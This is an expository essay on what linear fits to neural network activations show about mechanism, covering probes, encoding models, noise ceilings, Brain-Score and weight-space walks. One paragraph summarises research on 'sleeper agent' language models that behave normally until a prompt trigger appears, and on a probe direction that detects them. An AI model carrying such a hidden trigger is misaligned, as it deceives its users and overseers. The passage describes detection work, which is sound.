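# What linear fits to neural network activations show about mechanism, in brains and in AI models

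## Regression, probes and what a mechanistic claim says

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. A layer's activations form a vector with one entry per unit, which changes with the input. Training sets the weights, so people can build a network that performs a task well without knowing how it does so. Brains are even harder to understand, because neuroscientists can record from only a small share of the neurons and the recordings are noisy.

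Linear regression, which predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of others, is among the most common tools in both neuroscience and AI interpretability. Neuroscientists show the same images or sentences to a network and to an animal or a person, then predict the recorded neural activity from the network's activations. Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models arrive at their outputs, predict some labelled property of the input from the activations. Researchers in both fields often treat a good prediction as a finding about mechanism, namely that the brain works like the network or that the network uses the property. Whether the prediction supports such a claim depends on what the regression measures and what the claim implies.

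### One regression, two targets

Suppose a researcher presents $n$ inputs to a network and writes down the activations of one layer as a matrix $X$, with a row for each input and a column for each of the layer's $d$ units. Next to it stands a column $y$ of $n$ numbers to predict. The fit is

$$\hat{y} = Xw + c,$$

and ordinary least squares picks the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. If $y$ holds the responses of a recorded neuron, this is an encoding model. If $y$ holds a variable that the researcher has labelled, say the number of objects in each picture, it is a linear probe. When the labels are categories, the probe puts its weighted sums through a function that turns them into probabilities, which is the only change to the formula that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make for classification.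 The activations and the weighted sum are the same in both fields, and only the column $y$ differs. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026), which predicts brain activity from a model's activations, even uses the name "linear probes" for its regressions.

An older convention in neuroscience names the fits by their direction. In *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) use "encoding model" for a model that predicts brain responses from stimulus properties, and "decoding model" for one that predicts stimulus properties from brain responses. By this definition, a probe is a decoding model for an artificial network. The direction matters to them because stimuli cause responses. A network that predicts a neuron's response from an image works in the same direction as the brain, so it can serve as a hypothesis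 about what the brain computes. A decoder maps responses back to stimuli, so it shows the products of a computation but not the process. This is a fair reason to expect more from encoding models than from probes, although a hypothesis that predicts well may still be false.

### Scoring a fit

The usual score is the share of variance explained,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

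where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of $y$. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the fit does no better than guessing the mean every time. Many neuroscientists report the correlation $r$ between prediction and response instead. For ordinary least squares, scored on the data it was fitted to, $R^2$ is simply $r$ squared. On new data the two can part company, because correlation ignores errors of scale and offset while $R^2$ counts them and can drop below zero.

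A regression with as many weights as inputs can match any column $y$ exactly, noise included, so researchers fit the weights on some of the inputs and score the predictions on inputs they held out. For an encoding model, this score is called its predictivity. What the score can support depends on how much the held-out inputs differ from the fitted ones. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a decoder that tells cats from dogs. If it were fitted to recordings from the retina, it would probably succeed on new recordings of the same photographs, since any two photographs produce distinct patterns in the eye. Only a test on photographs of different cats and dogs gives evidence about whether the recorded region separates the two categories.

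Layers often have thousands of units and experiments far fewer stimuli, in which case infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty on large weights. It minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights harder towards zero. The weights themselves are poor evidence about which units matter, with or without the penalty. If one unit carries a signal plus some noise, and a neighbouring unit carries only the same noise, the best fit subtracts the neighbour. A unit with no information about the target then gets a large weight.

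Recordings bring one more complication. The same image evokes a somewhat different response each time, so even a perfect model of a neuron would predict its recordings imperfectly. The noise ceiling is the best predictivity that the reliability of the recordings allows. Take each response to be a repeatable signal with variance $\sigma_s^2$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$, and average over $n$ presentations. The highest attainable correlation, in the formula that Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give for long recordings, is

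$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/n}}.$$

The ceiling on $R^2$ is the same expression without the square root. With equal signal and noise variance and four presentations, a perfect model would reach an $R^2$ of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.89.

Nobody knows the signal variance in advance, so experimenters estimate the ceiling from the data. A common method splits the presentations into two halves and correlates their averages, which gives $r = 0.67$ in this example. The Spearman-Brown correction, $2r/(1+r)$, adjusts for each half having only half the data and gives 0.80. This is the upper bound on $R^2$, and its square root, about 0.89, is the upper bound on the correlation. Maier and colleagues point to earlier work showing that researchers often confuse the two. Here, that mistake would imply that a model with a correlation of 0.80 had reached the ceiling, when its $R^2$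 is only 0.64 out of an attainable 0.80. Maier and colleagues also found that existing estimators underestimate the ceiling in various settings, and dividing by too low a ceiling overstates the model's performance.

### Four claims

Once the score is in hand, there are at least four different things a researcher might assert, each stronger than the one before:

- The variable is decodable: a probe can predict it accurately from the activations.
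- Changing the variable inside the network changes the output.
- The variable plays a stated role: the output changes in the way that a particular account of the computation predicts.
- Two systems share a mechanism: their parts, and what those parts do together, correspond.

A held-out probe score is evidence of decodability, but not of any claim further up the list. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If a layer's activations predict which requests the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might hold another variable that causes both the activations and the refusals.

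To go further, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activations during processing and observing the effect. Ablation removes a unit, feature or direction, or sets it to a neutral value. A feature here is a variable as represented in some part of the activations, and a direction is a fixed weighted combination of units. Activation patching replaces activations from one input with those from another. If the intervention changes how often the model refuses, Joshi and colleagues would let the researcher claim that effect for the conditions tested, but not yet claim that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

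An account of a feature's role has to predict *which* output follows each intervention. Showing that an intervention has some effect is not enough, because many crude changes to a network disturb its output. Intervention faithfulness is how closely the results match the account's predictions. Below, a feature counts as "used" if changing it inside the network changes the output as its proposed role predicts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a finer scale with six levels. At the highest level, an account correctly predicts how changes it was not fitted to affect both the network's internals and its behaviour.

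A mechanistic claim says what each part of a system does and how the parts together produce the system's behaviour. For an artificial network, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) divides such a claim into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the location of each step in the network. A claim that a network shares the brain's mechanism also needs a mapping between the two systems. Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, applies a standard from the philosophy of science. Under this standard, the model's variables must map onto the representations, activities and organisation of the brain's mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must map onto causal relations in the brain, which regression scores do not describe.

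Testing such a mapping directly takes a lot of work, and in brains it is often impossible. Comparing the mechanisms of even two artificial networks has meant first interpreting each one in full, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). But, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) stresses, researchers can measure and manipulate every unit of an artificial network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain. An interpretability researcher therefore has less excuse for stopping at a probe than a neuroscientist has for stopping at an encoding model.

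### A network with two variables

Even a very small network can carry a variable that is decodable from its hidden layer but not used to compute its output. In this example, the inputs carry two independent variables, $a$ and $b$, each either +1 or −1. The hidden layer has two units, one holding $a$ and one holding $b$, so the hidden state is $(a, b)$. The output is $a$.

A probe for $b$ puts a weight of 0 on the $a$ unit and 1 on the $b$ unit. It is right on every input, with an $R^2$ of 1. When both variables are +1, flipping the $b$ unit to −1 leaves the output at +1, as does setting the unit to zero or patching in its value from any other input. Flipping the $a$ unit changes the output to −1. So $b$ is perfectly decodable but has no influence on the output. Real networks can also carry unused information left over from earlier processing. Trained language models, for instance, encode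 grammatical information that they do not use.

A null result from an intervention can also be misleading. Suppose two units both hold $a$, and the output is the sign of their sum. The network relies on both units, but ablating either one leaves the output unchanged. Barez and colleagues make the same point about experiments that erase a property from a model's activations, where unchanged performance may only mean that a redundant copy or another pathway preserved the behaviour.

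The next variation is probably closer to what happens with natural data. It has no $b$ unit, only a single unit carrying $a$, and $a$ and $b$ agree on 90% of inputs (as "there is a boat" and "there is water" might in photographs). Guessing $b$ from the unit's sign is right 90% of the time. If +1 and −1 are equally common for both variables, the correlation between the unit and $b$ is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, the least-squares prediction is $0.8a$, and $R^2$ is 0.64. Many published probes have done worse than this, even though the unit here does not carry $b$.

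Testing on inputs where $a$ and $b$ vary independently exposes this. The accuracy falls to 50%, and the $R^2$ of the old fit falls to −0.64, which is worse than guessing the mean. Ordinary held-out testing misses the problem because fresh inputs from the same source show the same 90% agreement.

An intervention can add to the confusion. A researcher who trusts the probe and flips the unit it picked out will see the output flip, and may conclude that the network uses $b$. Patching the unit's activation from one input into another with the same $b$ but a different $a$ corrects this mistake. If the unit carried $b$, the output would stay the same, but it flips.

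Decodability is still sometimes enough, because a probe can be a useful alarm whether or not the network itself uses the direction being probed. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The experimenters took simple prompts in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. They averaged the activations separately for each answer and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Projecting new activations onto that direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99% (a measure of ranking on which chance is 50%).

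### What a linear fit leaves undetermined

In the toy network each variable had its own unit. A regression score gives no assurance of that. Multiply the activations $X$ by any invertible matrix $A$, so that each new unit is a mixture of the old ones and no information is lost. Whatever weights $w$ worked before, the weights $A^{-1}w$ now give exactly the same predictions:

$$(XA)(A^{-1}w) = Xw.$$

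The regression can therefore make the same set of predictions before and after the remixing. Ordinary least squares chooses the best member of that set, so its fitted predictions don't change. Its predictions for held-out inputs don't change either, as long as there are enough data to fix the weights uniquely. For example, if the hidden state $(a, b)$ is replaced with $(a+b,\ a-b)$, the weights that recover $a$ go from $(1, 0)$ to $(½, ½)$ and every score stays the same, although neither unit now carries $a$ alone.

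Ridge regression is less indifferent, because the penalty depends on how large the weights have to be. Rotating the activations still changes nothing, but rescaling them does. Take a unit that carries $a$, use it to predict $a$, and set $\lambda$ equal to the number of inputs. The prediction is $0.5a$ and $R^2$ is 0.75. Shrink the unit's activation to a tenth of its size and, at the same $\lambda$, $R^2$ drops to about 0.02, with exactly the same information in the unit. So a difference between two ridge scores can reflect the scale of the activations and have little to do with their content. (Researchers usually tune $\lambda$ for each fit, which softens the effect.)

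Kriegeskorte and Douglas discuss the same ambiguity in brain research. Without a regularization penalty, all feature sets that span the same space predict the neurons' responses equally well. A penalty narrows the choice, but infinitely many feature sets still make identical predictions. They adopt the term "feature fallacy" for treating a model's predictive success as evidence that the brain has the model's particular features.

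A poor linear fit doesn't prove that a feature is absent, either. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which one unit stores two independent features, each 0 or 1, as their difference. No linear probe can get an $R^2$ above 0.5 for either feature. A simple nonlinear decoder, which reads positive values as one feature and negative values as the other, reaches 0.89 if each feature is present on a tenth of inputs, and gets closer to 1 as the features become rarer.

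More flexible decoders can make it too easy to claim that a system represents something. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) warn that looser rules for mapping a physical system onto a computational model may admit too many such claims. Barez and colleagues cite a result showing that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen causal model. Requiring the mapping to be linear limits this problem but does not remove it.

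### From a good prediction to a shared mechanism

The boldest of the four claims is also the one neuroscientists have most often drawn from encoding models. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) describes this reasoning in the literature: if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do; this model correlates with the data; therefore, it does what humans do.

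The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin object that nobody really believes its first premise, that a network does what humans do if it correlates with the data. Anyone who believed this would also have to accept that a network that does not do what humans do does not correlate with the data. Networks fail in unhuman ways on adversarial images, where imperceptible changes to a photo of a panda make the network label it a gibbon. Researchers who see these failures propose to repair the network rather than withdraw the claim that it correlates with the data.

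People accept the converse premise that if a model has the brain's mechanism, it will predict the brain's responses well. But to conclude from good prediction that the mechanism is shared is to affirm the consequent. This is invalid because something else may have produced the good prediction. Guest and Martin illustrate this with two clocks that have identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Each clock predicts the other's display perfectly, but opening up the clockwork would not show how the chip works.

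One reply is that science does not proceed by deduction, and that a good fit is meant as evidence, not proof. Guest and Martin partly agree. They do not recommend deductive rules for inductive problems, and they note that abduction, or inference to the best explanation, has the same form as affirming the consequent, though it only works when there are good explanations to choose from. So the inference from a good fit to a mechanism can be deductively invalid and still be reasonable. Its strength depends on how much more often models with the right mechanism predict well than models with the wrong one.

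Put some numbers on it. Out of 1,000 candidate models, let 100 have the right mechanism, a prior of 10%. Suppose 90% of these predict the neurons well (not all of them, since a correct model might still map badly onto the recordings), and that 80% of the remaining 900 do so too. That makes 90 good fits with the right mechanism and 720 with a wrong one, so the probability that a well-fitting model has the right mechanism is

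$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.81} \approx 11\%.$$

The good fit raised the estimate by about one percentage point. A bad fit would have been more informative, lowering it to about 5%. Raising the estimate from 10% to 50% would take about 19 independent good fits of this quality, and repeated tests of one network on similar images are not independent.

The good fit is weak evidence mainly because 80% of the models with a wrong mechanism also predict well. If only 5% of them did, the same fit would raise the estimate from 10% to 67%. Raising the share of models with the right mechanism that predict well from 90% to 100% would hardly help. The comparison method needs specificity, the ability to score the right mechanism above the wrong ones, and a high score for one model doesn't show whether the method has it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call overlooking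 this the "single-model-significance fallacy" and recommend testing many models and comparing how much of the explainable variance each one captures.

Cao and Yamins, cited by Grujičić, are more confident. They argue that networks trained to recognise objects are already similar enough to the visual system to count as mechanistic explanations of it. To draw that conclusion from encoding scores, one would need either a prior well above 10% or reason to think that few wrong mechanisms fit well. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), by contrast, concludes that high alignment scores may not be enough to infer similarity, and that a network's usefulness for prediction is a separate matter from its likeness to the brain. Researchers can measure how often wrong mechanisms fit well. For vision, the record of Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict neural responses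 and behaviour, suggests that the rate is high.

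## Visual cortex: many different networks predict the same neurons

Primates recognise objects with a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream. It begins in V1, where neurons respond to edges, and runs through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A linear classifier can identify the object in view from the activity of a population of IT neurons, even when the object's size, position and pose vary a lot. By the early 2010s, neuroscientists had accurate models of V1 neurons but limited success in predicting the responses of individual V4 and IT neurons.

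### Searching for good recognisers

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) looked for networks that recognise objects well and then checked whether those networks also predicted the responses of IT neurons. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in macaque IT while the monkeys saw 5,760 images. Each image showed a rendered object from one of eight categories, such as boats, chairs or faces, on an unrelated natural background.

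The candidates were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Each network had 57 parameters specifying its design, including the number of layers and the range from which its filter weights were randomly drawn. Yamins and colleagues evaluated 2,016 networks drawn at random, 2,043 from a search for networks that categorised images well and 1,876 from a search for networks that predicted IT well. They measured how accurately a linear classifier could categorise the images from each network's output layer, and how well an encoding model fitted to the same layer predicted the IT sites. The correlation between the two measures was 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those from the categorisation search. The best networks from the categorisation search also predicted IT as well as the best ones from the IT search, although the categorisation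 search used no neural data.

Yamins and colleagues then used a separate set of images, with different objects and backgrounds, to build a larger four-layer network that matched the IT sample's recognition accuracy. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its middle layers predicted V4 well. They concluded that optimisation for recognition had directly shaped the neural mechanisms of the ventral stream.

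The network's activations and the IT responses have something in common beyond the categories. Yamins and colleagues compared the network with an idealised observer that had perfect access to the category labels. The observer predicted IT neurons above chance but clearly less well than the network did.

Networks that recognise objects better also tend to predict neurons better, but this correlation has more than one possible explanation. The demands of recognition may have pushed networks and brains towards the same mechanism. Alternatively, a rich enough set of image features may help with both recognition and predicting neurons, whatever computation produced the features. Distinguishing these explanations requires networks that recognise objects equally well but work differently.

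### From activations to a Brain-Score

*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) turned the comparison into a public ranking. Their stated reasoning was that the networks most functionally similar to the brain will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf, 2020) describes such models as mechanistic hypotheses that neural and behavioural data can falsify.

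The main IT benchmark uses recordings by Majaj, Hong and colleagues from 168 sites in two macaques. The monkeys saw each image for 100 milliseconds, about 50 times over, and the benchmark averages each site's firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. Schrimpf and colleagues counted 2,560 images in 2018. The version that Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) describe in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* has 3,200 and works as follows:

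1. Run the 3,200 images through the network and write down the activations of one layer, chosen beforehand. This gives the matrix $X$, and the 168 sites' responses give 168 columns $y$.
2. Divide the images into ten folds of 320. Fit a linear map from activations to responses on nine of them and predict the responses to the tenth. Repeat until each fold has served as the test.
3. In each test fold, correlate predictions with recordings separately for every site, and take the median of the 168 correlations.
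4. Average the ten medians and divide by the noise ceiling, which is 0.82 for these data.

With $r_{j,f}$ for the correlation at site $j$ in fold $f$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{0.82}\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{f=1}^{10}\operatorname*{median}_{j}\, r_{j,f}.$$

A score of 0.70 means a typical raw correlation of 0.57. Squaring the score gives the share of explainable variance that is explained, here 49%. The 2014 network explained about the same share, though the images and fitting procedure differed slightly.

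The linear map in step 2 comes from partial least squares with 25 components. This method finds the weighted sum of units that covaries most strongly with the responses, then a second that captures what the first missed, and so on up to 25. It then predicts the responses from these 25 sums alone. Like the ridge penalty, this both limits how freely the regression can use thousands of units and makes the score depend on the scale of the activations.

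For example, suppose two units carry independent features $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with variance 1, and a neuron responds with $x_1 + x_2$. Partial least squares with one component weights each unit by its covariance with the neuron. The weights are equal, so the prediction's correlation with the neuron's response is 1. If the second unit's activations shrink to a tenth of their size, its covariance with the neuron also shrinks tenfold. $x_2$ then enters the prediction at a hundredth of its former strength, and the correlation drops to 0.71. The layer has lost no information, and the next layer could undo the change by multiplying its weights from the second unit by ten. A second component would restore the fit here, but a real layer has many more directions than the benchmark has components.

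The division in step 4 may also be wrong. Schrimpf and colleagues describe the reliability estimate as a split-half correlation with the Spearman-Brown correction, and they don't mention a square root. If the 0.82 comes from this formula, it is a ceiling on $R^2$, and the highest attainable correlation is $\sqrt{0.82} \approx 0.91$. Every published score on the benchmark would then be about 10% too high. The ranking would not change, because every network's score is divided by the same number.

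Maier and colleagues worked out when the split-half estimate of the ceiling is too low or too high. The method assumes that the signal repeats exactly. If the signal changes between presentations, for instance because an image becomes familiar or the electrodes shift between sessions, the two halves agree less and the estimate is too low, by an amount that shrinks roughly as one over the number of presentations. Noise shared across several presentations makes the estimate too high, because the method counts it as signal. The macaque data have about 50 presentations per image, so the underestimate is probably small there, but Maier and colleagues checked their formulas only against fMRI and EEG recordings.

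Other estimators can do worse. One that is common when each subject sees the stimulus only once predicts a subject's responses from growing pools of other subjects and extrapolates to an infinite pool. In simulations with a known ceiling, its estimates levelled off far too low. Maier and colleagues suspect that this is why models often score above these estimated ceilings. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the normalised one. For a Brain-Score of 0.70, the interval would be 0.57 to 0.70. This is much wider than the gaps between leading networks. The uncertainty matters for claims about how close a network is to being a complete model, but less for comparing two networks on the same data.

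### Near ties

In 2018, the top networks already had similar scores on Brain-Score, which then averaged V4, IT and behavioural benchmarks. Schrimpf and colleagues found that these scores rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The correlation was 0.92 among simple networks, but it was not significant among networks that classified at least 70% of the photographs correctly. The three highest-scoring networks were DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101. CORnet-S is a shallow network with recurrent connections, which feed activity back into earlier steps.

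Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, looked at how much the choice of architecture matters. They took nine networks with between 25 and 825 processing steps and between 1.24 million and 138 million parameters. The brain data were fMRI scans of 24 people viewing 62 images. For each of the 1,891 pairs of images, they measured how different the two activity patterns were in human IT and in each network layer. They then tested how well the network's differences predicted the brain's, rather than predicting the activity of single sites. To fit each network, they reweighted the main directions of variation within each layer, and then the layers themselves. They tested the results on images and people not used in the fit.

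Untrained and unfitted networks explained 12% of the explainable variance on average. Training on ImageNet alone raised this to 19%, fitting alone to 21%, and both together to 48%. After both, none of the 36 pairs among the nine networks differed by more than the human participants differed from one another. Before fitting, 8 pairs did. Architectures that did better untrained also tended to do better trained, but this relationship disappeared after fitting.

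The same nine networks also explained V1 well, once the fit gave more weight to earlier layers. Yet V1 and IT represent the images quite differently. One person's IT data correlated at 0.38 with the group average for IT, while the correlation across the two areas was only 0.16. So a single trained network with a fitted reweighting can match two dissimilar brain areas. Storrs and colleagues took the ties to mean that what the networks share, a deep hierarchy of local nonlinear filters, matters more than how they differ. Sixty-two images and noisy scans could also hide real differences between the networks, and the researchers added that a better model may exist.

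Larger comparisons have found the same thing, so small samples can't be the whole explanation. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* compared 72 networks on 16 regions of the human visual system. Removing convolution altogether made very little difference to the fits, though the training task had clear effects. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, tested 224 networks and compared ones that differed in a single respect. Convolutional networks and transformers fit the brain data nearly equally well. So did networks trained on images alone and networks trained to match images with text, which weakens the earlier evidence that the training task matters. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect. Many networks scored about equally well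 even though their representations clearly differed, and Conwell and colleagues suggested that the standard methods for linking networks to brains may be too flexible.

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained over 600 networks of varying size on varying amounts of data and tested them on the macaque benchmarks. Convolutional networks scored higher when trained on few images, but with enough data the architectures, including transformers, reached similar scores. The fitted curve for neural alignment levelled off at around 0.48, while the match to primates' behaviour in recognition tasks kept improving. This is a problem for the inference of 2014, because past a certain point a network can become more like a primate in which objects it confuses without getting better at predicting the neurons thought to produce this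 behaviour.

There is a more charitable explanation of the ties, which is that the networks really do learn the same things. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that networks with very different designs share a set of dimensions, and that these shared dimensions are also the ones that best match human fMRI data. They could reduce a network to fewer than ten of them with little effect on its similarity to the brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* found recurring dimensions across 162 networks, and neither architecture, training objective nor training data explained them on its own. If a handful of shared dimensions earns most of the score, the ties are no accident of the method. But the score then says little about everything else in the network, including how it computes those dimensions. (Another line of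 explanation looks at how a network's variance is spread over its directions, which bears on grid cells too.)

Stricter ways of linking networks to brains do separate some of the networks that tie under linear regression, which supports the suspicion that regression is too flexible. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) discusses a topographic network, whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. Matching each neuron to a single unit had distinguished this network from ones without such a layout, but linear regression from network to brain had not. But one-to-one matching is so strict that even one animal's neurons predict another's less well under it. Fitting ridge regressions in both directions, from network to brain and from brain to network, was a workable compromise and separated the networks better than a softened form of unit matching. This makes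 sense because a network with many features that the brain lacks can still predict the neurons, but the neurons cannot predict those extra features.

Another option is to limit how many units the regression may use, as *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) does with sparse regression. This can distinguish a network with a single unit that matches the neuron from one where prediction requires a weight on every unit, even if the two networks score equally without the limit.

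### What the backgrounds contribute

The macaque images put each object on a random background so that the background would carry no information about the object. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, used this design to test which part of the image the predictions depend on. They fitted the usual regression and tested it on 168 held-out pairs of images. The variance explained fell by more than half for all four networks they tested when the network was given the same object from the same viewpoint on a different background, compared with when it was given the same picture the monkey saw.

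Malhotra and Bowers conclude that a substantial part of the score is unrelated to object recognition, and that the rest may not reflect it either. Most networks rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely heavily on shape. Texture and shape are correlated in natural images, so a texture feature in the network could predict a shape-selective neuron.

But even a perfect model could show a large drop. Suppose a neuron's response is the sum of an object part and an independent background part with equal variances, and a model predicts both parts perfectly. In the swap condition, the model still gets the object part right but gets the background part wrong. Its correlation with the neuron falls from 1 to 0.5, and the variance it explains falls from 100% to 25%. The variance explained would fall by more than half whenever the background accounts for more than about 29% of the neuron's variance.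 The experiment therefore shows that IT recordings contain a lot of background information, and that a benchmark advertised as a test of object recognition rewards networks for predicting it, but not that the networks are inaccurate models of IT.

### One network, two scores

The networks in all these comparisons differ in many ways at once. Huang and colleagues instead adjusted the weights of a single trained network so that its Brain-Score changed while its outputs stayed almost the same.

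They measure the change in outputs with a loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x \left\| f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x) \right\|^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $\theta$ the new ones, $f_\theta(x)$ is the output for input $x$, and the average runs over a fixed set of inputs. At the start the loss is zero, which is its minimum, so its slope is zero as well. A small change $\delta$ in the weights then raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. $H$ gives the curvature in every direction. Trained networks typically have a few directions of high curvature, in which the outputs change fast, and a great many nearly flat ones. The flat directions make up the approximate null space that gives the method its name, Hessian null space continuation.

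The method takes a small step along flat directions and then a few steps of gradient descent on $\mathcal{L}$ to repair whatever damage the step did to the outputs. It repeats this many times and recomputes the flat directions as it goes. The walk can also have a goal. If $\varphi$ is any differentiable quantity that the experimenter wants to raise, the step direction is

$$d = (I + H/\mu)^{-1}\,\nabla\varphi.$$

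This multiplies the part of the gradient that lies along a direction of curvature $h$ by $1/(1 + h/\mu)$. That part barely changes when $h$ is far below the threshold $\mu$, and falls to about 1% of its original size when $h$ is a hundred times $\mu$.

One test of how much can change inside a network in this way used small recurrent networks trained to remember three binary values. The original networks stored each of the eight possible memories as a fixed point, a pattern of activity that stays the same when no input arrives. After an undirected walk, the networks had no fixed points and held memories in a different way. Their hidden activity kept drifting within eight separate regions, while their outputs stayed stable. In another test, a vision transformer's weights moved by only 1.3% and its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, yet by a standard measure its representations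 became less similar to the original's than a randomly initialised network's were. Random noise that reduced accuracy by as much left the representations almost unchanged, so damage alone doesn't explain the result.

Huang and colleagues could not follow the gradient of the official Brain-Score, because it uses partial least squares, an iterative procedure. Instead, they followed the gradient of a simpler score, from a ridge regression that predicts the neural responses from 64 fixed combinations of the network's features. They fitted the regression on half of the images used for this optimization and scored it on the other half. Starting from the same network, they raised this simpler score in one run and lowered it in another, then computed the official score for both resulting networks.

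The first network was the top model on the neural leaderboard, a transformer with 86 million parameters. Its IT score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, which is wider than the spread of about 0.074 across seven different architectures run through the same pipeline. The second network, a transformer with 22 million parameters, was the lowest scorer of the seven, and its score ranged from 0.546 to 0.627 on held-out images. The walks that moved the IT scores left predictivity for V1, V2 and V4 essentially unchanged.

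The top model's range of 0.101 applies to the images and recording sites used for steering. On images and sites not used for steering, the range was 0.039, about half the spread among architectures, so more than half of the movement was specific to the steering data. The outputs were also close to the original's but not identical, with the same top-choice label on at least 94% of images.

Ordinary retraining is also unlikely to move a score this much. The walks searched for extremes, and in the memory task the independently trained networks ended up close together by comparison. The experiment shows how far the score can move while the function barely changes, not how much the score typically varies between training runs.

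Even the 0.039 difference makes it hard to treat small gaps in the ranking as evidence for one architecture over another, since scores can differ that much within one network with one training history. The result is weaker evidence against the benchmark itself. Schrimpf and colleagues wanted a measure that could rank one model above another even if their outputs were identical, and the higher-scoring network may really be more like IT. Huang and colleagues don't report what changed inside the network between the two ends of the walk. If it was mostly scale, as in the example with two units, the score changed without a change in mechanism. If the mechanism did change, then two mechanisms produce nearly the same behaviour, and the only evidence for preferring one of them is the regression that the walk was designed to improve.

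### Driving neurons with synthetic images

The best argument for these models is that they can be used to control neural activity. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, fitted a network's activations to recordings from V4 in monkeys. They then adjusted the pixels of an image until the model predicted an extreme response at a chosen site, and showed the image to the monkeys. Many of these images looked like nothing in nature, and they drove the targeted sites beyond the levels natural images evoked. Bashivan and colleagues also had partial success in raising the activity of one site while holding down its neighbours, even where the sites responded to overlapping parts of the visual field.

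This is a much harder test than predicting responses to held-out photographs, because synthesis produces the images in which an accidental correlation between features is most likely to break. If a model has only a feature that tends to accompany the one the neuron responds to, an image synthesised to contain as much of the model's feature as possible may not contain the neuron's, and the neuron will probably not respond. A network that passes has captured something about what V4 neurons respond to, and the objection that it only exploits regularities in a set of photographs is much weaker.

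Successful control does not show that the network and V4 share a mechanism. The experimenters intervened on the image, so they tested the relation between images and responses, and any model that gets this relation right will pass, however it does so. For instance, remixing a layer's units need not change any of the predictions, and if the predictions are the same, the search for the most effective image ends at the same image. Successful control therefore cannot distinguish between two networks that make the same predictions in different formats or by different internal steps.

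I therefore count neural control as strong evidence that a model's predictions extend to new kinds of stimuli, but only as indirect evidence about mechanism. It rules out wrong mechanisms whose predictions fail on synthetic images. Nobody knows how many wrong mechanisms remain, because V4's actual mechanism is unknown. Measuring how often a wrong mechanism gets a better linear fit than the right one requires a target whose mechanism is known in advance, so Han and colleagues used artificial networks in place of the brain.

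## Known networks in place of the brain: can the fit find the right one?

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran the usual comparison with networks of known architecture in place of the brain and checked whether the right architecture scored highest. If it reliably did, the near ties on Brain-Score would suggest that the tied networks model the visual system about equally well. If it did not, the comparison may be unable to tell a good model from a bad one.

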